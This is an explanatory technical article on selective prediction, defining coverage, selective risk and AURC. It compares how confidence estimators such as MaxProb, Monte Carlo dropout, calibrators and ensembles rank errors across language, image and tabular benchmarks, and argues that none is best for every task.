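# Why no single uncertainty method is best for every task: selective prediction and the case for testing across tasks

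## What is selective prediction, and what does it mean for one confidence estimator to beat another?

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model decline to answer. The model makes a prediction for every input, a confidence estimator scores each prediction, and the system shows only the predictions that score high enough. The remaining inputs may go to a radiologist, a loan officer or a larger, slower model. People see fewer answers, and a smaller share of them is wrong.

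The idea is much older than deep learning. Chow studied character recognition with a reject option in 1957, and *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) described, in terms researchers still use, the trade-off between how much a classifier answers and how often it errs. There are now many more confidence scores to choose from. Some need no extra computation, while others need dozens of model runs per input or a second trained model, and the best score on one task is often not the best on another. Before asking why, it helps to define "best" exactly, because even with five questions it can be unclear which score is best.

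### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

Write $f$ for the predictor, $\kappa$ for the confidence estimator and $\tau$ for a threshold that the operator sets. For an input $x$ the system outputs

$$
\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

On a test set of $n$ inputs, coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs alone:

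$$
\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\kappa(x_i) \ge \tau], \qquad
\text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} \ell_i \, \mathbb{1}[\kappa(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\kappa(x_i) \ge \tau]}.
$$

The loss $\ell_i$ is usually 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes selective risk the error rate among the answered inputs. Other losses fit the same formula. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) suggest one minus the Dice score for medical image segmentation. The Dice score measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one.

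Lowering the threshold lets more answers through, and the error rate among them usually rises. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted this curve for a network that sorts small images from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. Its error rate was about 29% when it classified every image and about 6% when it classified only the half it was most confident about. A perfect confidence score would have ranked every right prediction above every wrong one, keeping the risk at zero up to about 71% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the distance between a real system and this perfect ordering, at a given coverage, the "selective classification gap".

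To compress the curve into one number, Geifman and his co-authors took the area under it, AURC. With no tied scores, this is the selective risk averaged over the $n$ possible coverage levels:

$$
\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{risk at coverage } \tfrac{k}{n}.
$$

Lower values are better, but a deployed system doesn't run at every coverage level at once. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) explain that an operator either sets a tolerable risk and maximizes coverage, or sets a coverage and minimizes risk. Either way, the operator chooses the threshold using held-out labelled data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose it with a statistical guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, they could guarantee an error rate below 1% with probability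 99.9% while the network answered about 78% of the images. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the held-out data.

### Five questions, two estimators

Suppose a model answers five questions, three correctly (C) and two wrongly (X). Estimator A ranks the answers C C X X C from most to least confident, and estimator B ranks them C X C C X. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives the following risks.

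| Coverage | A: answer added | A: selective risk | B: answer added | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | C | 0 | C | 0 |
| 40% | C | 0 | X | 1/2 |
| 60% | X | 1/3 | C | 1/3 |
| 80% | X | 1/2 | C | 1/4 |
| 100% | C | 2/5 | X | 2/5 |
| **AURC** | | **0.247** | | **0.297** |

A has the lower AURC. A perfect ordering would score 0.13 here, and a random one would score 0.4 on average. A is better at 40% coverage, B is better at 80%, and they tie at every other level. An operator who can accept one wrong answer in four would get four answers from B but only two from A. An operator who can accept no wrong answers would get two from A and one from B. So A beats B on average over coverage levels, but not for the first operator.

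A wins the average because AURC charges more for confident errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrote AURC as a weighted sum of the individual losses, in which the weight depends only on rank. If $r_i$ is the rank of an answer counted from the least confident, and $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, the weight is

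$$
\frac{1}{n}\left(H_n - H_{n-r_i}\right).
$$

With five questions, an error in the most confident position adds 0.457 to AURC. An error in the next position adds 0.257, then 0.157, 0.09 and finally 0.04. A's two errors add 0.157 + 0.09, while B's add 0.257 + 0.04, mostly from the one early mistake. On a very large dataset, the weight of an error tends to $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs with a lower score, so it grows without limit towards the top of the ranking. This weighting is reasonable if confident mistakes are the dangerous ones, but it is a choice. Two other summaries, AUROC_f (the chance that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one) and AUGRC (which counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs), weight errors differently.

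### Where the scores come from

MaxProb, also called softmax response, is the estimator that needs the least computation. A classifier typically ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs (logits) into positive numbers that sum to one, and MaxProb is the largest of these. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that it is a poor guide when read literally. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise 91% confidence, and wrong predictions on the same task averaged 86%. Even so, a random correct digit prediction had a higher MaxProb than a random wrong one about 97% of the time. No ranking could do better than MaxProb if the softmax values were the true probabilities, but they are not, so another estimator may rank predictions better.

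Dropout switches off random units in a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time, runs the input through the network repeatedly and combines the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, ran a BERT-base question-answering model thirty times per question and compared two common ways of combining the outputs into a confidence score. The system could answer 57.5% of questions at 80% accuracy when the score was the average probability of the chosen answer, but only 24.5% when it was the negative variance of that probability. MaxProb, which uses a single run, reached 48.2%.

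Ensembles apply the same averaging to several networks that start training from different random weights. Both approaches multiply the compute needed for inference, and ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training. Averaging can also change the answers. Zhou and colleagues point to work suggesting that ensembles help mostly by improving the predictions, which would lower AURC even if the confidence scores were no better at identifying wrong predictions.

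Label smoothing is a change to training that is meant to make the model less overconfident, and MaxProb on the resulting model serves as the score. The network trains towards a mixture of the usual target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and the uniform distribution. With ten classes and a mixing weight of 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that on ImageNet, a large 1,000-class image benchmark, label smoothing gave slightly lower risk than ordinary training at high coverage but higher risk as coverage dropped, so the curves crossed as in the five-question example. At a tolerance of 1% error, the smoothed models answered almost nothing. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the training gradients, which push down the largest logit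 harder when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

A calibrator is a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is correct. It is trained on labelled examples that the first model has not trained on. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with only seven hand-chosen inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, also tried a calibrator that takes the full text as input. For large language models, a common calibrator is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

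The last family builds abstention into training. Some image classifiers get an extra output class for "abstain", and a lower score for that class means higher confidence. SelectiveNet, which Pugnana and colleagues put in its own category, trains a separate output to decide which inputs to keep, using a loss that includes a target coverage. Language models can learn to say "I don't know". TruthRL, for example, rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and an error with −1.

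A language model trained to abstain has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single point on the risk-coverage plane, where the other families give a curve. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. We can't tell from these figures which abstains better, because the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore compare risks at matched coverage. In their test of TruthRL, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the starting model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% when the starting model itself abstained using a strong confidence score. TruthRL still had the lower risk because training had taught it to answer more questions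 correctly, not because it was better at picking out errors. Any method that changes the predictor as well as the score, such as label smoothing or ensembles, can likewise lower risk without getting better at picking out errors.

### In-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial data

The source of the test inputs affects how well each of these scores ranks errors. Varshney and colleagues distinguish three settings, which their duplicate-detection task illustrates. The model trains on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, and must decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing.

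- **In-domain** test data come from the training source, here further Quora pairs that the model has not seen.
- **Out-of-domain** data pose the same task with material from another source. MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs from news articles, is an example.
- **Adversarial** data exist to make models fail. The PAWS datasets contain pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, along the lines of "Can a cat infect a dog?" and "Can a dog infect a cat?". A model that relies on shared words will call these duplicates, probably with high confidence.

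Deployed systems often receive a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, so Kamath and colleagues tested on an equal mix of questions from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset used for training, and questions from other sources. A mix is harder than either part alone because the estimator has to rank familiar and unfamiliar inputs on one scale. MaxProb did well within SQuAD but was overconfident on questions from other sources, so the system answered too many of them.

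### Two neighbouring problems

Selective prediction is easy to confuse with calibration, partly because of the term "calibrator". Calibration requires stated probabilities to be right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time. Selective prediction only requires confidence scores to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Ding and colleagues give two small examples of the difference. A model that is right half the time and reports 0.5 for every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding when to abstain. A model that reports 1 for every correct prediction and 0.9 for every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because the predictions given 0.9 are never right. Since only the order matters, any rescaling that preserves it, even raising every probability to the thousandth power, leaves the risk-coverage curve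 unchanged.

Miscalibration hurts selective prediction when it is uneven across inputs. Uniform overconfidence does no harm because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. But if a model is overconfident on one group of inputs and well calibrated on another, it will rank errors from the first group above correct answers from the second. Kamath and colleagues saw this with MaxProb on mixed data.

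Out-of-domain detection identifies unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated it and error detection as separate problems, even though they used MaxProb for both. Abstaining on every unfamiliar input would be too cautious, since models get a fair number of them right, and it would not prevent errors on familiar ones. Xia and colleagues report that scores designed for out-of-domain detection do poorly at selective classification. Recognising unanswerable questions is also a different task, because it means abstaining when no one could answer from the given passage, whereas a selective system should abstain even on an answerable question if its model would get it wrong.

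### What it takes to dominate

Measured by AURC, one estimator dominates another over a set of tasks if its AURC is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. Dominance is a much stronger claim than a better average, because a method can lose narrowly on several tasks and still have the better average if it wins one by a large margin. Once each of two methods has beaten the other on some task, neither can dominate the other, however many tasks are added.

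The same test works within a single dataset, with coverage levels in place of tasks. In the five-question example, neither A nor B passes it against the other. Ding and colleagues prove that, for two models of equal accuracy, one risk-coverage curve dominates the other exactly when the same holds for their ROC curves, the plots that underlie AUROC_f. For such models, the area under the risk-coverage curve and AUROC_f therefore give the same winner when one risk-coverage curve lies below the other throughout, but they can give different winners when the curves cross.

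Which confidence estimator does better can depend heavily on the tasks tested and the exact version of each method. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared MaxProb with the variance form of Monte Carlo dropout on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the curves were nearly identical. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with MaxProb and more than 20% with dropout. If nearly identical curves count as a tie, MaxProb dominated dropout across those three datasets. In the 2020 question-answering results, the variance form lost to MaxProb again, but the averaged form of dropout beat MaxProb by about nine percentage points of coverage at 80% accuracy.

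## What happened when the same methods were tried on several language tasks?

By 2022, researchers had proposed several ways to improve on MaxProb for language tasks, but had mostly tested each one on a single kind of task. Varshney and colleagues ran the same methods on 17 datasets covering three kinds of task. They concluded that no method beat MaxProb consistently and by a considerable margin, and that a method that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another. Their tables support both conclusions, although one of their statements about adversarial data is too strong.

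### Six models, seventeen datasets

All the predictors in the study were versions of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. BERT-base is an encoder, so it processes text but doesn't generate any. A small output layer on top picks a label or, in question answering, marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage. Varshney and colleagues trained six of these models, each on a different dataset, and tested them all on in-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial data.

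Three of the six models were trained for natural language inference (NLI), which means classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each was trained on one of SNLI, MNLI and DNLI (which comes from dialogue) and tested on the other two as out-of-domain data. There were also four adversarial NLI sets, including HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts such as assuming that two sentences agree because they share words. Two more models were trained to detect duplicates, one on QQP and the other on MRPC, with two PAWS sets as the adversarial tests. The sixth was trained to answer questions on SQuAD and tested on five other question sets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The study's 17 datasets include no adversarial set for question answering, but the results include adversarial figures for the SQuAD model, so it is unclear what those figures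 measure.

The study compared MaxProb with Monte Carlo dropout (using 10 or 30 runs per input), label smoothing and three calibrators. Label smoothing was left to the classification tasks. The first calibrator was a random forest much like that of Kamath and colleagues, except that on the classification tasks it also saw which label the model had predicted. The second used the same inputs but learned a graded target instead of a plain right or wrong. If $p$ is the MaxProb score, the target was

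$$
s = \begin{cases} 0.5 + p/2 & \text{if the prediction is correct} \\ 0.5 - p/2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}
$$

The target is 0.05 for a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence and 0.25 for one made with 50% confidence, so confident errors lower the calibrator's score the most. The third calibrator was another BERT-base model that read the full text.

The 2022 study trained all three calibrators on in-domain data only, so it did not test them under the conditions where calibrators had looked most useful. The calibrator of Kamath and colleagues did best when it was also trained on some out-of-domain questions, even ones from a different source than the test questions. It then answered 56% of questions at 80% accuracy, against about 48% for MaxProb.

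### In-domain and out-of-domain results

The table gives AURC times 100 for four of the six models and four of the methods. Dropout is the version with 30 runs, and the calibrator is the random forest with the right-or-wrong target.

| Trained on | Test data | MaxProb | Dropout | Label smoothing | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | in-domain | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| QQP | out-of-domain | 31.72 | 23.61 | 27.92 | 31.09 |
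| QQP | adversarial | 60.90 | 62.52 | 61.92 | 61.22 |
| SNLI | in-domain | 2.78 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 2.57 |
| SNLI | out-of-domain | 23.34 | 23.81 | 22.42 | 22.47 |
| SNLI | adversarial | 32.40 | 32.47 | 31.70 | 33.00 |
| DNLI | in-domain | 7.36 | 6.69 | 5.13 | 3.88 |
| DNLI | out-of-domain | 53.59 | 53.67 | 53.04 | 52.35 |
| DNLI | adversarial | 51.85 | 53.24 | 53.67 | 52.91 |
| SQuAD | in-domain | 6.71 | 6.00 | n/a | 6.15 |
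| SQuAD | out-of-domain | 46.73 | 44.35 | n/a | 45.93 |
| SQuAD | adversarial | 33.69 | 33.05 | n/a | 33.27 |

In-domain, dropout with 30 runs beat MaxProb for all six models and had the lowest AURC of any method for five of them. The gains were small, ranging from 0.20 points on QQP to 0.78 on MRPC. DNLI was the exception. There the calibrator cut AURC from 7.36 to 3.88, while dropout only got it down to 6.69. The calibrator also had a lower risk than dropout at every coverage level on DNLI, so no choice of threshold would have reversed the result. (It had an unusual advantage on this dataset, where the predicted label was itself a good clue to whether the model had erred.)

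Out of domain, dropout produced both the largest gain over MaxProb in the study and some small losses. For the QQP model, it cut AURC from 31.72 to 23.61, about a quarter. It also improved AURC by more than two points for the MRPC and SQuAD models. But it was slightly worse than MaxProb for the SNLI model (23.81 against 23.34) and the DNLI model (by 0.08), despite needing thirty runs per input.

The two random-forest calibrators did better than MaxProb out of domain for all six models, even though they were trained without any out-of-domain data. Eight of these twelve gains were below one point. The largest were 3.19 points for the graded version on QQP and 2.32 for the other version on MNLI. Varshney and colleagues describe the out-of-domain gains as negligible, apart from dropout's on QQP. That is fair for most of them, but calibration takes little compute and never did worse than MaxProb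 out of domain. It seems to deserve more attention than their description suggests, at least from someone who expects a lot of unfamiliar inputs.

The calibrator that read the full text failed, more than doubling in-domain AURC for five of the six models. Varshney and colleagues suspect that the texts a model gets right look too similar to those it gets wrong for a second model to tell them apart, and that the softmax probabilities are much easier to learn from.

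Two averages in the paper's introduction are easy to misread. Varshney and colleagues report an average in-domain gain of 0.28 points for dropout on NLI, which matches the version with 10 runs. With 30 runs, the average gain was 0.51. They also report an average out-of-domain improvement of 0.08, but dropout with 30 runs on NLI had an average loss of the same size. It was worse by 0.47 for the SNLI model and 0.08 for the DNLI model, and better by 0.30 for the MNLI model.

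### Did every method do worse on adversarial data?

In the preprint, Varshney and colleagues wrote that all the methods failed to match MaxProb on adversarial data. They softened this to "most" in the introduction of the published version, but the results section still has all methods doing worse. Their appendix tables don't bear this out. Counting the two dropout versions separately, the tables allow 35 comparisons with MaxProb on adversarial data. The other method lost 28 of them and won seven:

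- For the SQuAD model, both versions of dropout and both random-forest calibrators beat MaxProb. Only the full-text calibrator lost.
- For the SNLI model, label smoothing won by 31.70 to 32.40.
- For the QQP model, the graded calibrator (60.68) and the full-text calibrator (60.25) both beat MaxProb (60.90).

All seven gains were smaller than one point, and four of them came from the unidentified question-answering set. So the tables support the weaker claim that these methods usually did worse than MaxProb on adversarial data and never did much better. MaxProb did worse than they did in 25 of 35 in-domain comparisons and 26 of 35 out-of-domain comparisons, though often narrowly.

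The reversal is clearest for dropout on duplicate detection. The abstract describes dropout as the best method for that task, and it did perform best both in-domain and out of domain. On the PAWS sets, however, the two dropout versions had the highest (worst) AURC for both the QQP and MRPC models. Varshney and colleagues attribute this to the poor accuracy of the individual runs that dropout combines.

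These adversarial differences may matter little in practice. An AURC of 60.9 means the QQP model's error rate, averaged over coverage levels, was about 61% on a task with two possible answers. Reversing every answer would have lowered the AURC to 39.1. Nobody would deploy either the MaxProb or the dropout system on such inputs, so the 1.62-point gap between them is little reason to prefer one.

MaxProb can also rank adversarial inputs worse than chance. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) report that a BERT-base classifier misclassified 68.9% of inputs from ANLI, another adversarial NLI set. A random ordering would therefore have an AURC of about 68.9 on average, but MaxProb had 71.3 because the model's confident answers were wrong more often than its less confident ones. On HANS, MaxProb had 52.9, compared with 51.9 for a random ordering. A method can therefore beat MaxProb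 on data like these and still be no better than chance at deciding when to abstain.

### Sixty trials on familiar data

Varshney and colleagues report one figure per method and test condition, with no repeated runs, so it is hard to know which of the smaller differences would still appear if the models were trained again. Gu and Hopkins (2023) addressed this for in-domain data in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*. They also used BERT-base, on six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. Two of the tasks, MNLI and MRPC, were also in the 2022 study. They trained the model on each task ten times from different random seeds, for a total of sixty trials. They used half of each training set for training and the other half for tuning, and reserved the official development set for the final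 comparison.

Gu and Hopkins computed dropout scores from 30 runs per input, using either the average or the negative variance. They scored each method by what they call refinement, which equals AUROC_f when no scores tie. Results varied so much between seeds that they found it hard to pick a winner from the plots, so they estimated how often each method would beat MaxProb on a randomly chosen task and seed. For both forms of dropout, the 95% confidence interval for that rate was 62% to 85%.

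About 44 wins in 60 trials would give an interval of that width. The interval is probably too narrow as a guide to new tasks, because it treats the sixty trials as independent even though the ten trials on each task share the same training and test data. Gu and Hopkins say it is fair to question whether GLUE represents language tasks in general.

These results agree with the 2022 study where the two overlap, though they look more favorable to dropout overall. In-domain, dropout with 30 runs also beat MaxProb for all six of the 2022 models. Even if dropout's true win rate is only about 74%, six wins out of six would happen about one time in six. Dropout's losses in the 2022 study came out of domain and on adversarial data, which Gu and Hopkins did not test. For MNLI, they used only the part of the test data that matches the training sources.

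The two papers also use different standards. A win rate counts a tiny win the same as a large one, whereas Varshney and colleagues looked for gains that were both consistent and considerable. Dropout could win three out of four trials by margins so small that most operators would not think them worth thirty model runs.

Gu and Hopkins separated dropout's effect on ranking from its effect on the answers more cleanly than Varshney and colleagues did. They took each answer from an ordinary run with dropout off and used the thirty extra runs only to score it. Varshney and colleagues attribute the benefit of more runs to more accurate combined answers, so some of dropout's gains in their tables may come from better predictions rather than better ranking. Even with the answers held fixed, Gu and Hopkins found that dropout ranked them better than MaxProb in most trials.

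### An earlier comparison that favoured MaxProb

In *The Art of Abstention*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021) had found dropout "consistently worse" than MaxProb on MRPC, MNLI and QNLI (another GLUE task). They tested BERT-base, BERT-large, a compact relative called ALBERT and an older type of network, the LSTM. The only exception in their main results was BERT-large on one half of the MNLI test data. How much worse dropout was depended a lot on the model. On MRPC, replacing MaxProb with dropout raised the area under the risk-coverage curve by about 13% for BERT-base, but nearly tripled it for ALBERT.

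These were in-domain tests, so a change of domain can't explain why Xin and colleagues disagree with Gu and Hopkins. The number of runs may explain part of the disagreement. Xin and colleagues used the variance form with ten runs, and their follow-up showed that dropout needed at least twenty to match MaxProb. But Gu and Hopkins saw only slightly better results with thirty runs than with ten, so the number of runs may not explain all of it. Xin and colleagues also used a dropout rate of 1%, after finding that higher rates did worse.

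They were more hopeful about a method of their own, error regularization. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model is more confident in a wrong prediction than in a right one:

$$
L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i \,\text{wrong},\; j \,\text{right}} \max\big(0,\; \kappa(x_i) - \kappa(x_j)\big)^2,
$$

where $\kappa$ is the MaxProb score and the sum runs over pairs within the current training batch. They tried this version and another that used each example's error record over the whole of training. The better of the two lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve by about 10% on average. That figure is somewhat flattering, because it takes the better version after the fact, on the same data used for evaluation, and neither version was better throughout. When Gu and Hopkins tested error regularization with batches of 8 and 16 examples, they found some promise but no clear advantage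 over MaxProb. They thought it would need batches of at least 32, which didn't fit in their machine's memory.

Some of the disagreement could be noise. MRPC's development set has only about 400 sentence pairs. On a test set of that size, a single wrong prediction at the very top of the ranking adds about 1.6 points to AURC when it is multiplied by 100. That is twice the in-domain gain from dropout on MRPC in the 2022 study.

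### Later tests on similar models

Later tests on encoders have not clearly favoured either method. In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) found that dropout gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but that a single softmax run was competitive and sometimes better, with much less computation.

Hossain and colleagues, who were mainly testing a new method of their own, also reported AURC for MaxProb and for dropout with ten runs. Dropout did better on SQuAD 2.0, where the task was to decide whether the passage answers a question (31.50 against 31.86), and on SNLI (17.52 against 17.72). MaxProb did better on MNLI, HANS, ANLI and the IMDb film reviews, where the gap was widest (6.40 against 6.95). So on MNLI, dropout did worse than MaxProb in-domain in 2026 after doing better in 2022, with the same type of model. However,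 the 2026 classifier was right only about 72% of the time, compared with about 85% for the BERT-base model of Xin and colleagues, and its AURC with MaxProb was 14.46, against 5.47 in the 2022 study.

The reversals were much larger on medical text. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) scored each estimator so that 0 means no better than abstaining at random and 1 means a perfect ordering. They looked only at the first half of the inputs a system would reject.

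| Task | MaxProb | Dropout, averaged | Dropout, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Diagnosis from outpatient records | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Assigning medical codes | 0.25 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

On the first task, both forms of dropout were clearly better than MaxProb. On the second, only the averaged form was, which fits what Kamath and colleagues had seen in question answering. On the third, both forms were worse than random, and the averaged form had the lowest score of the 17 estimators compared. The rows differ in more than the type of task. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose their encoders to suit each task, and the third row uses a different accuracy measure because each document can have several codes. They kept every dropout layer active, following earlier work in which dropout beat MaxProb only under that condition, so a careless implementation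 doesn't explain the result.

Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed a hybrid score that combines MaxProb with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. Its best version scored 0.34 on predicting medical codes, the top result, but 0.47 on predicting hospital deaths, just behind dropout. They acknowledge that there might not be a single best uncertainty measure.

### How far this applies to present systems

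People still build systems on small encoders, and these studies are directly relevant to them. For example, *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) is about using BERT models to pick out medical terms in clinical text. For such systems, MaxProb is a reasonable default, and dropout is worth trying if the inputs will resemble the training data and the extra runs are practical. The medical results are a good reason to test either method on the actual task first.

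The figures probably don't transfer to large language models. A BERT classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so its highest probability is easy to interpret, whereas a large model that writes free text spreads its probability over many wordings of the same answer. Thirty runs per question also take far more compute with a large model. The adversarial sets target shortcuts that models of BERT's generation relied on. If a newer model can detect when a change of word order changes the meaning, PAWS is not adversarial for that model, and the reversal seen with dropout there may not occur.

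The BERT results rule out the claim that any one of these methods is best for every task and model, because that claim would have to hold for BERT too. They don't show how often the ranking changes in larger or newer models, or which method would usually come first. Even encoders have been tested only narrowly. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026), which tests dropout on 19 transformer models, notes that most earlier work on dropout covered only a few model families. The follow-up studies don't answer these questions for large language models either, because Gu and Hopkins left out text generation, while Vazhentsev and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues tested only encoders.

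## Do the rankings also change for image and tabular models?

The rankings also change for image and tabular models, and some of the reversals are far larger than those in the BERT results. The comparisons are also broader, covering more methods, datasets and kinds of unfamiliar data. Ensembles come closest to ranking first in every comparison, although their advantage seems to come more from better predictions than from better confidence scores.

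### Four research fields, six image datasets

In the early 2020s, researchers in four fields (misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification) were proposing confidence scores for image classifiers. Each field had its own tests, so methods from different fields were rarely compared. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested methods from all four on the same images and scored them all by AURC. Its benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six datasets, including camera-trap photos of animals (iWildCam), tissue slides with and without tumours (CAMELYON) and photos of house numbers (SVHN).

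Jaeger and colleagues tested the scores on in-domain images and three kinds of unfamiliar data. The first was corrupted versions of familiar images, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. The second showed known classes in unfamiliar variants, such as tissue from another hospital. The third came from classes the model had never seen, so every answer was wrong. For this third kind, they removed the model's errors on in-domain images and tested whether a score ranked the unseen classes below the correct in-domain answers. They ran most of the scores on both fairly small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

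They concluded that no published method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. The two baselines were MaxProb and Monte Carlo dropout with softmax outputs averaged over 50 runs. One or the other was best or close to best on everything except unseen classes.

If we instead treat dropout as an alternative to MaxProb, as the language studies did, the in-domain results are similar to theirs. Dropout beat MaxProb on all six datasets with the convolutional networks and on five of the six with the transformer. On unfamiliar variants of known classes, the better method depended on the classifier. Dropout beat MaxProb on three of four datasets with the convolutional networks but lost on all four with the transformer.

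The table gives AURC times 1000 for the transformer, so a score of 62.5 means an average selective risk of 6.25%. Mahalanobis distance, a method from out-of-distribution detection, measures how far the model's internal representation of an image is from those of the training classes.

| Dataset | Test data | MaxProb | Dropout | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON | in-domain | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
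| CAMELYON | another hospital | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |
| iWildCam | in-domain | 86.1 | 113 | 188 |
| iWildCam | known classes, shifted | 70.6 | 145 | 170 |
| iWildCam | unseen classes | 267 | 163 | 360 |
| CIFAR-10 | in-domain | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |

On CAMELYON, dropout made about four fewer errors per 100,000 answers in-domain, averaged over coverage levels, but about 24 more errors per 100 answers on tissue from another hospital. Its small in-domain gain would have been a poor reason to choose it. Some of the extra errors may have come from worse answers rather than worse ranking of answers by uncertainty.

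The pattern is reversed on iWildCam, where dropout lost in-domain but clearly won on unseen classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout's effect depended on the classifier. It nearly doubled the transformer's AURC but lowered the convolutional network's from 93.0 to 81.4.

Mahalanobis distance did well on some unseen classes but not others. On held-out SVHN digits it scored 124 to MaxProb's 147 (lower is better), although it did worse in-domain, with 5.21 to MaxProb's 4.02. On unseen iWildCam animals it lost by a wide margin. Jaeger and colleagues found that methods from out-of-distribution detection did best when the unseen images were unrelated to the original task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of everyday objects. The softmax baselines usually beat these methods on corrupted images and unfamiliar variants of known classes.

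Two methods that train an extra output or network show similar reversals with the convolutional classifiers. On CAMELYON, DeepGamblers, which adds an "abstain" class, had the best in-domain AURC of any method (4.08, against 10.1 for MaxProb), but its AURC on the other hospital's tissue was much worse than MaxProb's (218 against 143). ConfidNet, which trains a second network to estimate the probability the classifier gives the true class, beat MaxProb on both CAMELYON tests, but its AURC on iWildCam was more than twice MaxProb's.

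Most of these figures are averages over five training runs, so they are steadier than the single runs in the study by Varshney and colleagues, but they still depend on the training settings. In another table in the paper, MaxProb on the transformer has an in-domain AURC of 177 on iWildCam and 1.0 on CAMELYON, instead of 86.1 and 0.09, presumably because the settings differed. On both datasets, that difference is larger than dropout's in-domain gain or loss. Dropout's collapse on the other hospital's tissue is much too large to attribute to training settings.

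### Eighteen methods and five criteria

FD-Shifts ranks methods by a single measure. Pugnana and colleagues asked whether the best method also depends on what the operator wants. They compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data, with target coverages from 70% to 99%. They used five criteria: the error rate, how closely a method kept to the coverage target, how it treated minority classes, its coverage under a guaranteed error rate, and how it responded to meaningless images.

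To compare error rates across datasets of different difficulty, they divided each method's error rate by that of a rule that always predicts the most common class. This relative error is 0 for a method that makes no mistakes and 1 for a method that does no better than the rule. The table shows some of the strongest and weakest results.

| Criterion | Among the best | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|
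| Relative error, two classes, 70% coverage | MaxProb, 0.363 | DeepGamblers, 0.564 |
| Relative error, more than two classes, 70% coverage | Ensemble with averaged softmax, 0.117 | REG, 0.256 |
| Minority share among answered inputs, divided by its normal share, 70% coverage | AUCROSS, 0.997 | SelectiveNet, 0.375 |
| Coverage at the strictest error limit | SCROSS, 0.558 | REG, about 0.16 |
| Actual error divided by that limit | Ensemble with averaged softmax, 0.316 | REG, 2.97 |

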